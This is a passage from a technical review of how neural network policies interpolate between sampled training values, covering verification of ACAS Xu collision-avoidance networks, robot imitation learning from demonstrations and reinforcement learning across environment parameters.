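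Christensen and colleagues replaced the proofs with an exhaustive check of the grid. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which issues turns, and VCAS, which issues climbs and descents. They trained the networks, ran them at every grid point and stored every point where the advisory was wrong:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
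| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

The combined system is correct at every grid point by construction, which is also why the training used the whole table, with no separate test set. Overfitting normally harms performance on new inputs, but here the networks only have to memorise a finite list. Such training gives no reason to expect good behaviour between the points, so the design never runs the networks there. In flight, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point before it consults either the safety net or the network (Section 6 of the paper). The network was supposed to replace the rounded table with a continuous function, but used this way it is a compressed form of that table.

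The guarantee therefore covers only the grid. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers of machine-learning systems for limits on how much worse a model could do on new inputs than on its training data. Christensen and colleagues argue that this difference is exactly zero for their system, because they have tested every possible input. That is true once the inputs have been rounded, but whether the advisory for the nearest grid point is safe for the aircraft's actual position depends on the table and its spacing.

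### Checking every point or proving whole boxes

Suppose the table's advisory is a strong left turn at distances of 10,000 and 12,000 feet. A network matches both entries but changes to a weak left turn between 10,700 and 10,900 feet. Checking every grid point would not reveal the fault. The method based on boxes would fail to prove that the network agrees with the table over the whole interval, so it would put the interval in the safety net. The method based on grid points would leave the fault in the network but never trigger it, because it would treat a distance of 10,800 feet as 10,000.

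Checking the grid points is therefore a valid guarantee only if the deployed system rounds its inputs. If someone later removed the rounding to get smoother behaviour, the guarantee would no longer hold, even though the network and its test results were unchanged.

Proofs over boxes have a limit too, because they can't show where the network should switch from one advisory to another. If the table's advisories differ at the corners of a box, the proof presumably has to accept more than one advisory inside it. The network could then switch anywhere in the box and still pass, as in the earlier example of two routes. The proof can still rule out an advisory that appears at none of the corners.

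Checking grid points is much faster than proving a property over a continuous region. Jia and Rinard rounded their networks' inputs to a grid of 860,672 points. Evaluating every point on one processor core took 0.4 seconds for the smaller network and 0.9 seconds for the larger. One safety property involved only 60 grid points, and checking them took 0.002 seconds for either network. A program that proved the same property over the continuous region took 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger, because its work depends on the network's internal calculations.

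Jia and Rinard also suggest rounding inputs to a finer grid than the table's. The network would then interpolate at the extra points, and a developer could still check every input it might receive. The table has no entries at the extra points, so the developer could not check there whether the network agrees with the table, only whether it follows general rules, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead.

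### What formal verification found

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested rules of this kind on the original 45 networks without rounding. Their program treats each network as a system of equations and searches a continuous region for an input that breaks the rule. If no such input exists, the rule holds throughout the region, including between the table points. They tested ten properties:

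- In 42 networks, they proved two rules against advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead.
- For a distant and much slower intruder, they proved a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" in 41 networks, and the search ran out of time on the other four.
- A related rule, that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score in such cases, failed in 35 of 36 networks. The developers' explanation was that the networks favour repeating the previous advisory, and they decided that this was acceptable.
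- Six other properties covered one network each. Four held, one search ran out of time and one property failed.

The proofs about an intruder directly ahead are good evidence that a network fitted to grid points can behave consistently throughout a continuous region. They are weaker than proofs that the network agrees with the table, because any turn would satisfy them, even one in the wrong direction. The program also used ordinary computer arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its rounding errors prevent a strict guarantee.

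The single-network property that failed requires that, after a weak left turn and with a large vertical separation, the network either continues the weak left turn or advises "clear of conflict". Boniol and colleagues tested the same property on their table and found that it held at every point. The network's failure could come from a poor fit at a table point, a fault between points, or a difference between the two versions of the table. Running the network at the table points in that region would confirm or rule out a poor fit.

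Other properties fail in the table itself. One requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, but Boniol and colleagues found exceptions when the previous advisory was a weak or strong right turn. They describe such results as a discrepancy with the networks, but Katz and colleagues had proved this property for only one network, and each network handles only one previous advisory. Anyone who uses the table to define correct behaviour still has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong in these cases.

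Rules about single advisories also can't show whether the aircraft will avoid each other, because the advisory can change every second. Bak and Tran therefore worked backwards from collisions. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, divided all possible collisions into about 1.3 million groups, and calculated which earlier states could have led to each group. When they found a path back to a normal starting position, they replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

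Bak and Tran usually found a collision in under a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within the system's range of about 60,000 feet, but couldn't get out of the way. They proved, however, that the rounded system was safe when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They stress that such a proof does not carry over to the networks without rounding.

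Only some of these collisions could have come from gaps between training points. The slow ownship probably needed an earlier warning, which denser sampling within the same range would not provide. Replaying each encounter with the original table would help separate the causes. If the table also led to a collision, the network's interpolation would not be the main problem.

One collision does suggest a specific fault in how the networks represent angles. A few seconds before impact, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°, both of which mean directly behind the ownship. As with the object on a turntable, a tiny movement makes the number for the angle jump, but here that number is the network's input instead of its output. Christensen and colleagues suggest the same remedy, replacing each angle with its sine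 and cosine.

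## Robot and simulation policies trained at a set of parameter values

The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table with a correct advisory at every grid point. Robots often learn from demonstrations instead, which is called *imitation learning*. A person steers the robot through a task several times, and a network learns to produce the same movements from the robot's camera images. If the object being handled starts in a different place each time, its starting position is the environment parameter and the demonstrated positions are the training grid. The images usually show where the object is, though the robot doesn't receive the position as a number.

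A finer grid takes a lot of work, because someone has to move the object and do the whole task again for each new point. It therefore matters how far from the demonstrated positions a policy still succeeds.

### Pressing a button at 441 positions

Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *DemoGen*, measured this directly. A simulated arm had to reach for a button and press it, with the button anywhere in an area of 30 by 40 cm. They trained policies on scripted demonstrations from four sets of button positions, ranging from a single position to the full area. They then tested each policy with the button at 441 positions, 21 along each axis, so neighbouring positions were at most 2 cm apart. A second version of the task used a button a quarter of the size and required more precision.

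The experiments used 3D Diffusion Policy, a network that receives a cloud of points from a depth camera and generates a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random numbers. After the simulated robot carries out three movements, the network receives a new cloud of points and generates the next movements.

The policies succeeded mostly in patches around the demonstrated positions, and these patches were smaller for the small button. Xue and colleagues conclude that demonstrations must cover the whole workspace for a policy to work throughout it.

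Their more detailed analysis also found some interpolation. The area where the robot could press both sizes of button was much more than nine times as large with nine demonstrated positions as with one. A denser set with many more demonstrations produced an area with a similar outline, so extra demonstrations near the middle did little for positions further out.

A robot that only repeated the nearest demonstration would miss the button's centre by the distance between the button and that demonstrated position, and would succeed if this distance were no greater than the tolerance τ. Each demonstration would cover a circle of area πτ², so nine demonstrations could cover at most nine times the area of one. The larger increase therefore suggests that the policy was doing more than repeating demonstrations. A likely reason is that nine demonstrations contain plenty of evidence that the movement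 should depend on the button's position, while a single demonstration contains none.

If a policy interpolates and misses by only a × r at distance r from the nearest demonstration, with a below 1, it succeeds within a circle of radius τ/a around each demonstration, where τ is the tolerance. It then succeeds everywhere on the table if the fill distance, the greatest distance from any point on the table to the nearest demonstration, is at most τ/a. Halving the tolerance halves this limit, so covering the same table takes about four times as many demonstrations. This is roughly consistent with the smaller patches for the smaller button.

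Each position on the maps represents a single attempt, so an isolated success or failure may be due to chance. The maps also don't show where the robot pressed when it missed. A robot that copies demonstrations would press where a demonstrated button had been, whereas one that interpolates badly would probably press between two such places.

### Precision and the number of demonstrations

Xue and colleagues also tested a task that requires more precision. The robot picks up a peg whose lower end is 3 cm wide and inserts it into a socket with a hole 4 cm wide. The peg and the socket each start anywhere in their own 40 by 20 cm area. The researchers trained policies on 25 to 400 demonstrations at random positions and tested them on all 2,025 combinations of 45 peg positions and 45 socket positions.

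The study compared 3D Diffusion Policy with four versions of an ordinary diffusion policy that uses 2D images. One version learned to process images from scratch, and the others used the pretrained image networks R3M, DINOv2 and CLIP. 3D Diffusion Policy did best. DINOv2 and CLIP clearly beat training from scratch, but no version removed the need for demonstrations throughout the workspace.

Increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 150 improved the 3D policy's performance by 37%, but increasing it from 150 to 200 improved performance by only 6%. All policies trained for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. If peg positions are scattered at random over the area, the average distance from a new position to the nearest one is about 1.4 cm with 100 positions, 1.2 cm with 150 and 1.0 cm with 200. These distances are close to the 1 cm tolerance, which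 fits the idea that precise tasks need a demonstration nearby. But the distances shrink steadily, so they don't explain why the improvement nearly stopped after 150 demonstrations. Other errors may have become more important by then.

The task was hard because it combined tight tolerances with varied starting positions. When the objects always started in the same places, the robot needed far less data to learn it.

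The same pattern appears in a set of simpler tasks. The table gives the average success rate over three training runs, for policies trained on 1, 10 or 25 demonstrations:

| Task | Area of possible positions | 1 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 15 × 15 cm | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Press a toaster's handle | 20 × 30 cm | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| Open a tap | 30 × 30 cm | 23% | 89% | 100% |
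| Press a small button | 40 × 40 cm | 4% | 52% | 84% |
| Pick up a cube | 40 × 40 cm | 0% | 29% | 74% |

The size of the area explains only part of the difference. Ten demonstrations of opening a tap amount to one per 90 square centimetres, and the robot succeeds 89% of the time. Twenty-five demonstrations of picking up a cube amount to one per 64 square centimetres, but the robot succeeds only 74% of the time. A robot can probably push a tap's handle at many points along its length, whereas it has to close its gripper around the cube.

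### Copying on real robots

Real-robot policies trained with a demonstration at only one position come close to working like lookup tables of demonstrations. Xue and colleagues trained policies for eight tasks on one human demonstration each, plus two replays of it to vary the camera noise. The policy for picking up a cube succeeded in 10% of trials over 10 positions, the one for rolling up plasticine in 8.3% over 12, and the one for hanging a mug on a rack in 6.3% over 16 combinations.

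A robot that always succeeded at one position and failed everywhere else would have these success rates. The same is true of the other four single-arm tasks. Xue and colleagues describe the policies as blindly replicating the demonstrated trajectory.

However, a single demonstration can't test interpolation, and the test positions, 15 cm apart, were too widely spaced to measure how far success extended around the demonstrated position. For the cube, the robot's working range grew as Xue and colleagues demonstrated more positions, but it did not extend beyond those positions. The button maps, with test positions at most 2 cm apart, are better evidence about performance between demonstrated positions, and they show that the policies interpolated over short distances.

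In the paper's main result, the average success rate on the eight tasks rose from 11% to 74.6% after Xue and colleagues generated artificial demonstrations from the original ones. For each single-arm task, they generated demonstrations at the positions they later tested. They also generated others up to 1.5 cm to each side, because even small errors in object placement affected the policies. The higher success rate is therefore mostly for positions on the grid, whose points are 15 cm apart, and positions halfway between those points remain untested.

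### A large pretrained policy at new table heights

Large pretrained policies can also copy their training demonstrations. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested π0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained it further on 300 demonstrations of picking up a pen and putting it in a holder, all at a table 80 cm high, then tested it at 72, 80 and 90 cm.

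Like many robot policies, π0 also receives the robot's measurements of its own pose, called the *proprioceptive state*. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials at each height:

| Version | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pose readings | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Readings shifted to match the table's height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Up to 5 cm of random noise in the height reading | 24 | 30 | 11 |
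| Without pose readings | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without pose readings, wider wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the second row, Zhao and colleagues changed only the reading, so that the hand's height above the table looked the same as in training, and the robot succeeded every time. This means the rest of the policy could already handle the new heights. In the demonstrations, the hand's absolute height reliably indicated when to close the gripper, so the network could use it and rely less on the images.

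Removing the reading works because the policy outputs movements relative to the hand's current pose and the camera is mounted on the wrist, so it moves with the hand. When the hand is 10 cm above the pen, the wrist camera's image is almost the same at any table height, and the same movement is correct. The policy therefore doesn't have to interpolate over table height.

Collecting more demonstrations does not make up for a lack of variety in them. Zhao and colleagues collected 10,000 shirt-folding demonstrations over about 80 hours, with the robot's arms always in the same place. They then moved one arm by 15 cm, or both arms apart by 15 cm each. The policy with pose readings succeeded in 18% of trials, and the policy without them succeeded in 83%.

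Each policy trained at only one height or arm position, so all these tests are outside the trained range. They explain how a policy can come to copy, but they don't measure interpolation. Zhao and colleagues could measure it by training at 72 and 90 cm and testing at 80 cm. A policy with pose readings might do much better in that test, because the same hand height would no longer always go with the same movement.

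### Held-out values in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. Training values are easy to add in a simulator, and researchers often draw hundreds or thousands.

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), was an early large comparison. They trained agents on six control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a one-legged robot hop. They drew new values for two or three physical parameters in every episode, then tested the agents on new draws from the same ranges. With simple networks, the standard algorithm A2C reached its goal in 77% of test episodes and PPO, another standard algorithm, in 71%, compared with 78% for both when trained and tested at a single setting. On a combined measure of performance outside the training settings, A2C scored 64% and PPO 48%.

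Packer and colleagues call the test within the training ranges interpolation, but it is a weak test of gaps between training values, because 15,000 training episodes sample the three parameters about as densely as a grid with 25 values of each. PPO reached the 20-metre hopping goal in 86% of episodes at a single setting, but in only 40% across the ranges. Gaps are unlikely to be the main cause of the lower rate when the sampling is this dense. A version of PPO that concentrated on the worst tenth of its training episodes almost doubled the success rate, which also suggests that PPO was failing at settings very similar to those in its training.

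Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, deliberately left a gap in the training range. Each range in this table stands for four evenly spaced values:

| Task | Parameter | Training values | Held-out values in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Ground friction | 0.80–0.95 and 1.20–1.35 | 1.00–1.15 |
| Walking | Foot length | 0.09–0.105 and 0.13–0.145 | 0.11–0.125 |
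| Spinning with a finger | Finger size | 0.05–0.0875 and 0.15–0.1875 | 0.10–0.1375 |
| Running | Torso length | 0.60–0.75 and 1.00–1.15, plus 1.25, 1.40 and 1.50 | 0.80–0.95 |

For friction, neighbouring training values are 0.05 apart within each group, but the gap between the groups is 0.25. The fill distance is therefore 0.125, five times what it would be without the gap. The held-out values are 0.05 or 0.10 from the nearest training value, so they test interpolation much better than new draws from a densely sampled range would.

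The agents saw only images and did not receive the parameter. In ZeUS, Sodhani and colleagues' method, a network summarises the last five steps as a list of numbers, which the policy uses. Training encourages the distance between two summaries to match how differently their environments behave. The distances between summaries had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the true differences in torso length, but only 0.23 when this part of the training was removed.

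There is a theoretical reason to want such distances. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy is optimal for a setting whose summary is at distance d from that of the new setting. If the learned models are exact, Sodhani and colleagues' bound on the loss of return at the new setting is

γd / (2(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99, as in most of the experiments, a distance d of 0.1 allows a loss of up to about 5 out of a maximum return of 100, which is small enough to be useful. But d measures how much the environment's behaviour changes, not how far apart two friction coefficients are. If a small change in friction makes the robot slip, d could be large even between close coefficients.

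ZeUS did better than the other methods outside the trained range, but the paper presents the interpolation results only as learning curves, with no table of scores. Three of the eight torso lengths in the extrapolation test, 1.25, 1.40 and 1.50, were also used in training, so that test is easier than it seems. In another test, which varied the target running speed, the agents trained at eight speeds from 0 to 3, about 0.43 apart. The eight test speeds were on average only 0.09 from the nearest training speed, and only two of them, 1.11 and 1.47, were close to the middle of a gap between training speeds.

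In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) report more precise results using Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and trains inside that model. They drew 100 training values once and reused them throughout training, then tested the agent at other values inside and outside the training range. They scored it on a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score of a specialist trained at or near the test value.

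One task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. Prasanna and colleagues varied gravity, motor strength or both, and the agent received either direct measurements or images. This gives six experiments, and the table averages their scores:

| Agent | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at one value, not told the parameter | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Trained at 100 values, not told | 0.96 | 0.67 |
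| Trained at 100 values, told as part of its observations | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Trained at 100 values, told in every part of the model | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Interpolation was close to the specialists' level and much better than extrapolation. In the other task, balancing a pole, every agent trained at 100 values scored 1.00 at untrained values inside the range.

Prasanna and colleagues don't report separate scores at the training values, so these scores still don't measure between-sample gaps. The training values are also close together. When only one parameter varies, 100 random values leave gaps that average about 1% of the range. Each score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes it less sensitive to a few unusual training runs, but it could hide severe failures at a few values between samples.

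### Telling the policy the parameter

Telling the agent the parameter raised its average interpolation score for walking by at most 0.03, even though Benjamins and colleagues proved that optimal behaviour at every value can require knowing the parameter. A little knowledge of the parameter may be enough, or the agent may be able to work it out. Dreamer keeps a memory of earlier steps, so it can learn how strong gravity is from how the robot moves. Sodhani and colleagues found that a small network could estimate the parameter very accurately from five steps of random movement.

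Memory may also explain why Dreamer balanced poles so well without receiving their length as input. The agent that Benjamins and colleagues trained on 64 pole lengths, also without the length as input, performed much worse than the specialists even at those lengths. In one version of Dreamer's task, however, the pole's length was visible in the images.

However, agents have difficulty learning to use memory. Packer and colleagues tested RL², a method that lets an agent adapt by remembering its recent experience. With A2C and PPO, it reached the goal in only 46% and 30% of episodes across the ranges, respectively, well below A2C and PPO alone. It also did badly at a single fixed setting, where there was nothing to adapt to, so the problem was mostly in training the network, and the results provide little evidence about whether adapting helps.

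How the network receives the parameter can also matter. When motor strength varied and the walking agent received direct measurements, it scored 0.96 without the strength value, 0.93 with the value added to its observations, and 1.00 with the value supplied to every part of the model. If the value is only in the observations, Dreamer has to store it in memory and carry it forward while predicting what will happen next, whereas supplying it to every part of the model keeps it available throughout. The differences are small, though, and adding the value to the observations did slightly better than leaving it out in most of the other walking experiments.

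Giving an agent the parameter helps far more when no single behaviour works across the range. In the actuator-inversion benchmark described earlier, agents that ignored the parameter did much worse than agents that received it on tasks that required incompatible behaviours. The two groups did equally well on the other tasks.

An extra input can also hurt performance if the training data doesn't vary it properly. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the hand-height input was accurate, but the policy had learned to use it at only one table height. A friction input would have the same weakness if every training episode used the same friction.

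### When interpolation succeeds

One reason for success is that a single behaviour may work throughout the range. The walking agent trained at only one value still averaged 0.91 across the interpolation range, so more training values could improve its score by only about 0.09. Sparse training values are unlikely to reduce the score much in such a task. The variety of training values clearly mattered for balancing a pole of varying length from images, where training at one length gave an interpolation score of 0.68 and training at 100 lengths raised it to 1.00.

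Another reason is feedback. If a robot's hand starts 10 cm from a button and the policy moves it 30% of the remaining distance at each step, the hand is about 0.3 cm away after ten steps (0.7¹⁰ × 10 cm). If the movements are a fifth too small at an untrained position, the hand covers only 24% of the remaining distance at each step and ends up about 0.6 cm away. A robot that planned the whole movement at the start and made the same error would stop 2 cm short.

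Feedback doesn't correct every error. If the policy's estimate of the button's position stays 2 cm too far left as the hand approaches, the hand will end up 2 cm too far left however many steps it takes. This may be why the button-pressing policies failed between demonstrations even though they took a new observation after every three movements. A wrist camera can help if the estimate improves as the hand gets closer. Feedback also comes too late if an early mistake has irreversible results, such as a hopping robot falling over or a gripper knocking the peg out of reach.

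Whether the remaining error matters depends on the task's tolerance. A hand that ends up 0.6 cm from the centre will press a large button but may miss a small one, so a success rate from an easy task is a poor guide to a precise one, even with the same robot and demonstrated positions. Walking and pole balancing are also fairly tolerant, because many slightly different movements keep the robot or the pole upright. Tolerance for small movement errors doesn't help where the right action switches abruptly between two training values, because a small error in the switching point can make the policy choose the wrong action.

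## How the choice of training values alone changes the policy

The choice of training values can change what a policy does across the whole range, including at values that stay in the grid when others change. The effect is clearest in a parameter-blind policy, because it often has to use the same behaviour for every value.

### The two routes with the parameter hidden

In the earlier two-route task, the safe route always gives a reward of 0.6, and the risky route gives 1 if c is below 0.55 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent can no longer observe c. It then can't choose a route based on c, and choosing at random can't beat always taking the route with the higher average reward. If training uses each grid value equally often, the risky route's average reward is the share of grid values below 0.55, so the agent learns to take that route if the share is above 0.6.

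| Training values | Risky route's average on the grid | Route the agent learns | Its average over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.50 | safe | 0.60 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.67 | risky | 0.55 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.50 | safe | 0.60 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.60 | either | 0.55 or 0.60 |

Adding one training value switches the policy from the risky route to the safe one, although the environment hasn't changed. This changes the return even at values that both grids share, lowering it from 1 to 0.6 at c = 0 and raising it from 0 to 0.6 at c = 1. A parameter-conditioned policy wouldn't have this problem, because it can take the risky route at c = 0 and the safe one at c = 1.

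The agent trained on three values averages 0.67 on those values, and the agent trained on four averages 0.6 on its own, so a developer who compared these training scores would choose the three-value agent, which has the worse policy. Its average over the whole range is only 0.05 lower, but it earns no reward on 45% of the range.

The choice of grid changes the policy in this example because the two routes are nearly equally good over the whole range. If the safe route yielded 0.9, all four grids would lead to the same policy.

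### Spacing, offset, endpoints and weights

Going from three training values to four brings the values closer together, puts the interior ones in new places, and reduces the two ends from two thirds of the grid to half. In this example, we can make each of these changes separately.

**Offset.** The grids 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 both have three values, a spacing of 0.3 and a fill distance of 0.3. The agent learns the risky route on the lower grid, where two values are below 0.55, and the safe route on the upper grid, where only one is. Fill distance can't predict this difference, just as it couldn't predict the effect of shifting the grid along the sine wave.

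**Endpoints.** An agent trained only on the interior values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 learns the risky route. Adding 1 makes it learn the safe route, while adding 0 instead makes the risky route look even better. An endpoint represents half as much of the range as an interior value, because the range extends to only one side of it, but it normally gets as many episodes.

Changing how often each training value appears can change the policy, even if the grid stays at 0, 0.5, 1. The agent switches to the safe route once more than 40% of episodes use c = 1. A developer could cause such a shift by accident, for example by giving every value the same number of simulator steps instead of episodes, which produces more episodes at values where episodes end early.

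Better weights can't always correct for a coarse grid. With training values 0, 0.5 and 1, weighting each value by the part of the range nearest to it gives weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The risky route's average then rises to 0.75, even further from the true 0.55, because the training value 0.5 represents everything from 0.25 to 0.75 and the route stops yielding reward partway through that interval.

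With n evenly spaced values that include both ends, the share below 0.55 is at most 0.55 + 0.45/n. This is below 0.6 for ten or more values, so the agent learns the safe route, as it also does with six to nine. Random sampling needs many more values to make the safe route reliable. If a developer draws three values uniformly at random and trains only on those, the agent has about a 57% chance of learning the risky route. The chance is still about 13% with 100 values and falls below 0.1% only with around 1,000.

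### Experiments that change the layout

Experiments that change only the training values are rare. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) came close in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game from *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (2018). A block moves right and must jump at one exact position to clear an obstacle. The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor at 11 heights, which makes 286 tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained on 18 of these and tested on the other 268.

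The 18 training tasks were chosen in three ways: on a "wide" grid to test interpolation, on a "narrow" grid to test extrapolation, and at random. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and a penalty on large weights | 17.8 (2.2) | 10.2 (4.6) | 9.3 (5.4) |
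| Bisimulation transfer | 17.9 (0.0) | 17.9 (0.0) | 30.9 (4.2) |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6 (10.0) | 9.3 (5.3) | 37.7 (10.4) |
| Random image filters | 50.7 (24.2) | 33.7 (11.8) | 71.3 (15.6) |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Bisimulation transfer reuses actions from trained states that have similar future rewards. Policy similarity embeddings train the network to treat states alike if the best actions in those states and the ones that follow are alike.

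The layout made a large difference, but no layout was best for every method. Dropout did better on the wide grid than on random tasks, while image filters did much better on random tasks. Random tasks may help because they include more obstacle positions. Eighteen random tasks cover about 13 of the 26 positions on average, while a regular grid of six positions and three floor heights covers six. The obstacle's position determines when to jump and the floor's height doesn't matter, so a grid that spreads its tasks across both wastes some of them. If so, a method that already ignores irrelevant changes in the picture would benefit most from the extra positions.

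This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the training values. The test tasks are all the tasks left out of training, so they change with the layout, and more of them are far from the training tasks when the grid is narrow. Agarwal and colleagues also tuned the methods on the wide grid, which may have favoured it.

Benjamins and colleagues varied the shape of the training set in their CartPole experiment with pole length and control interval. They trained agents on a full rectangle of combinations, an L-shape with a little variation in each arm, or an L-shape with none. Every agent trained for 100,000 steps, with ten runs per condition. Receiving the parameters as inputs gave an advantage at long control intervals, and this advantage was clearest with the thinner L-shape. One would expect the largest training set to produce the widest generalisation, and they call the result counterintuitive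 but don't explain it.

Cho and colleagues compared ways of choosing up to 15 training values for each of 22 problems, with three runs per method. They trained a separate policy at each chosen value and used the best of these policies at each test value. On the 12 control problems, choosing values at random and a greedy method that spreads them out both scored 0.890 on average, while their own method, which uses earlier results to choose the next value, scored 0.900. The differences were larger on some problems. When the mass of the cart in CartPole varied, random choice scored 0.90, the greedy method 0.83 and their own method 0.92.

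Taking the best policy at each test value prevents the reversal in the two-route example, because adding a policy cannot lower the score. The results therefore probably understate how much the choice of training values matters when one policy has to work across the whole range.

Another way to add values is to draw them more often. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares drawing a new camera position or background for every frame with drawing one for every episode. Drawing per frame raised success on real robots by roughly 3–8% for camera position and by up to about 13% for backgrounds. Part of the gain may come from the constant changes within an episode, which can train the policy to ignore the background, rather than from the larger number of values.

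### Separating the grid from luck

Two runs on the same grid can differ because of their *random seeds*, the numbers that determine the starting weights and other random choices. In the jumping task, the image-filter method solved 71.3% of tasks after training on random tasks and 50.7% after training on the wide grid. With 100 runs of each, the standard error of this 20.6-point difference is 2.9 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With three runs of each, the standard error would be 16.6 points, and the difference would be weak evidence. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the wide grid would score higher in about a quarter of comparisons between single runs.

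Bisimulation transfer is unusual in showing the effect of the grid without this noise. To one decimal place, its score didn't vary across runs on either the wide or the narrow grid, but on random tasks its standard deviation was 4.2 points. This suggests that the random tasks differed between runs and that starting weights made no difference to this method. If so, the 4.2 points come entirely from the choice of the 18 training tasks.

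When a study draws its training values at random, its results depend on both the values and the seed, and drawing a new grid for every run mixes the two effects. To separate them, a researcher can draw several grids and train on each with several seeds. The spread within a grid then measures the effect of the seed, and any spread between the grids' averages beyond what the seed alone would produce measures the effect of the values.

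Choosing values after seeing the results makes the problem worse. Cho and colleagues include an "oracle" that chooses values using the performance of every policy at every value, and it scored 0.930 on the control problems. Some of its lead over the other methods must come from choosing good values, but some may come from picking policies that happened to train well. Training again at the oracle's values with new seeds would show how much of the lead remains.

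### Control time-steps

A digital controller acts at intervals, and the interval's length is one of the parameters developers most often fix at a single value. This matters because a controller that works at one interval can fail at another. Suppose a system has an error x, and at each step a simple controller sets the error's rate of change to −kx and holds it there for Δ seconds. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − kΔ. The error disappears after one step if kΔ = 1, and it grows without limit if kΔ is above 2.

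The controller doesn't know Δ, so it has to use the same k at every time-step. Suppose training chooses the k that makes the largest multiplier on the grid as small as possible, ignoring its sign:

| Training time-steps | k | Multiplier at 0.1 s | At 0.3 s | At 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.1, 0.5 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |

The controller trained only at 0.1 seconds is perfect there but unstable at 0.3. Adding a longer time-step to the training values makes the controller gentler at every time-step. At 0.1 seconds, reducing the error to 1% takes one step in the first row, 7 in the second and 12 in the third. In this example only the shortest and longest training values matter, so adding 0.3 to the last grid would not change the controller. If training minimised an average instead of the worst case, every training value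 would have some influence.

Benjamins and colleagues found similar brittleness in a trained policy. They trained an agent to swing up a pendulum at the default settings, then tested it with each setting at 0.1 to 2.2 times its default. Performance depended strongly on the time-step, gravity, pendulum length and maximum speed. Changing the pendulum's starting angle or speed made little difference. The time-step also affects how accurately this simulator calculates the motion, so acting too often or too rarely may not be the only cause of the drop in performance.

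Training at several time-steps can help. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) describes an agent that learns to predict its surroundings from a mixture of time-steps. It performed well at a range of observation rates with no more data or training steps than a baseline. Drawing on the sampling theorem, the paper argues that the fast and slow processes in a physical system suit different sampling rates. However, the model also receives the time-step as an input, which could account for much of the benefit. In the table, a controller that knew Δ could set k = 1/Δ and be perfect at every time-step. Separating the two effects would require training a model on the mixture without this input.

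Cho and colleagues found that reused policies could beat specialists on the pendulum, as on their traffic benchmark. The specialists for each time-step scored 0.81 on average, while the best of 15 policies trained at random time-steps scored 0.83. Presumably, some time-steps are easier to learn at, and policies trained there also work at neighbouring ones.

### Wide ranges and cautious policies

The gentler controller illustrates a common concern about domain randomisation, that a policy that has to work over a wide range may become too cautious, even under ordinary conditions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between robustness and precision, and recommends measuring the real robot first, then randomising only what remains uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that very broad ranges can cause this caution without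 fixing the failures that occur in use.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports an experiment with three range widths for a walking humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.201 metres per second with the reference ranges, 0.265 with wide ranges and 0.345 with narrow ones. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The reference ranges had already been tuned for the trade-off between narrow and wide ranges, so it isn't surprising that they did best. The experiment changed the ranges of several parameters together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

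Training on a wider range of values doesn't always make a policy more cautious or less precise. *Explosive Jumping with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2025) compares three jumping policies for a four-legged robot, one trained on flat ground and the other two on ground that varied by up to 2 cm and 4 cm respectively. The policy trained with the most variation landed most accurately on every test terrain, and all three had similar success rates. The uneven ground came in later stages of training, so extra practice may account for part of the improvement.

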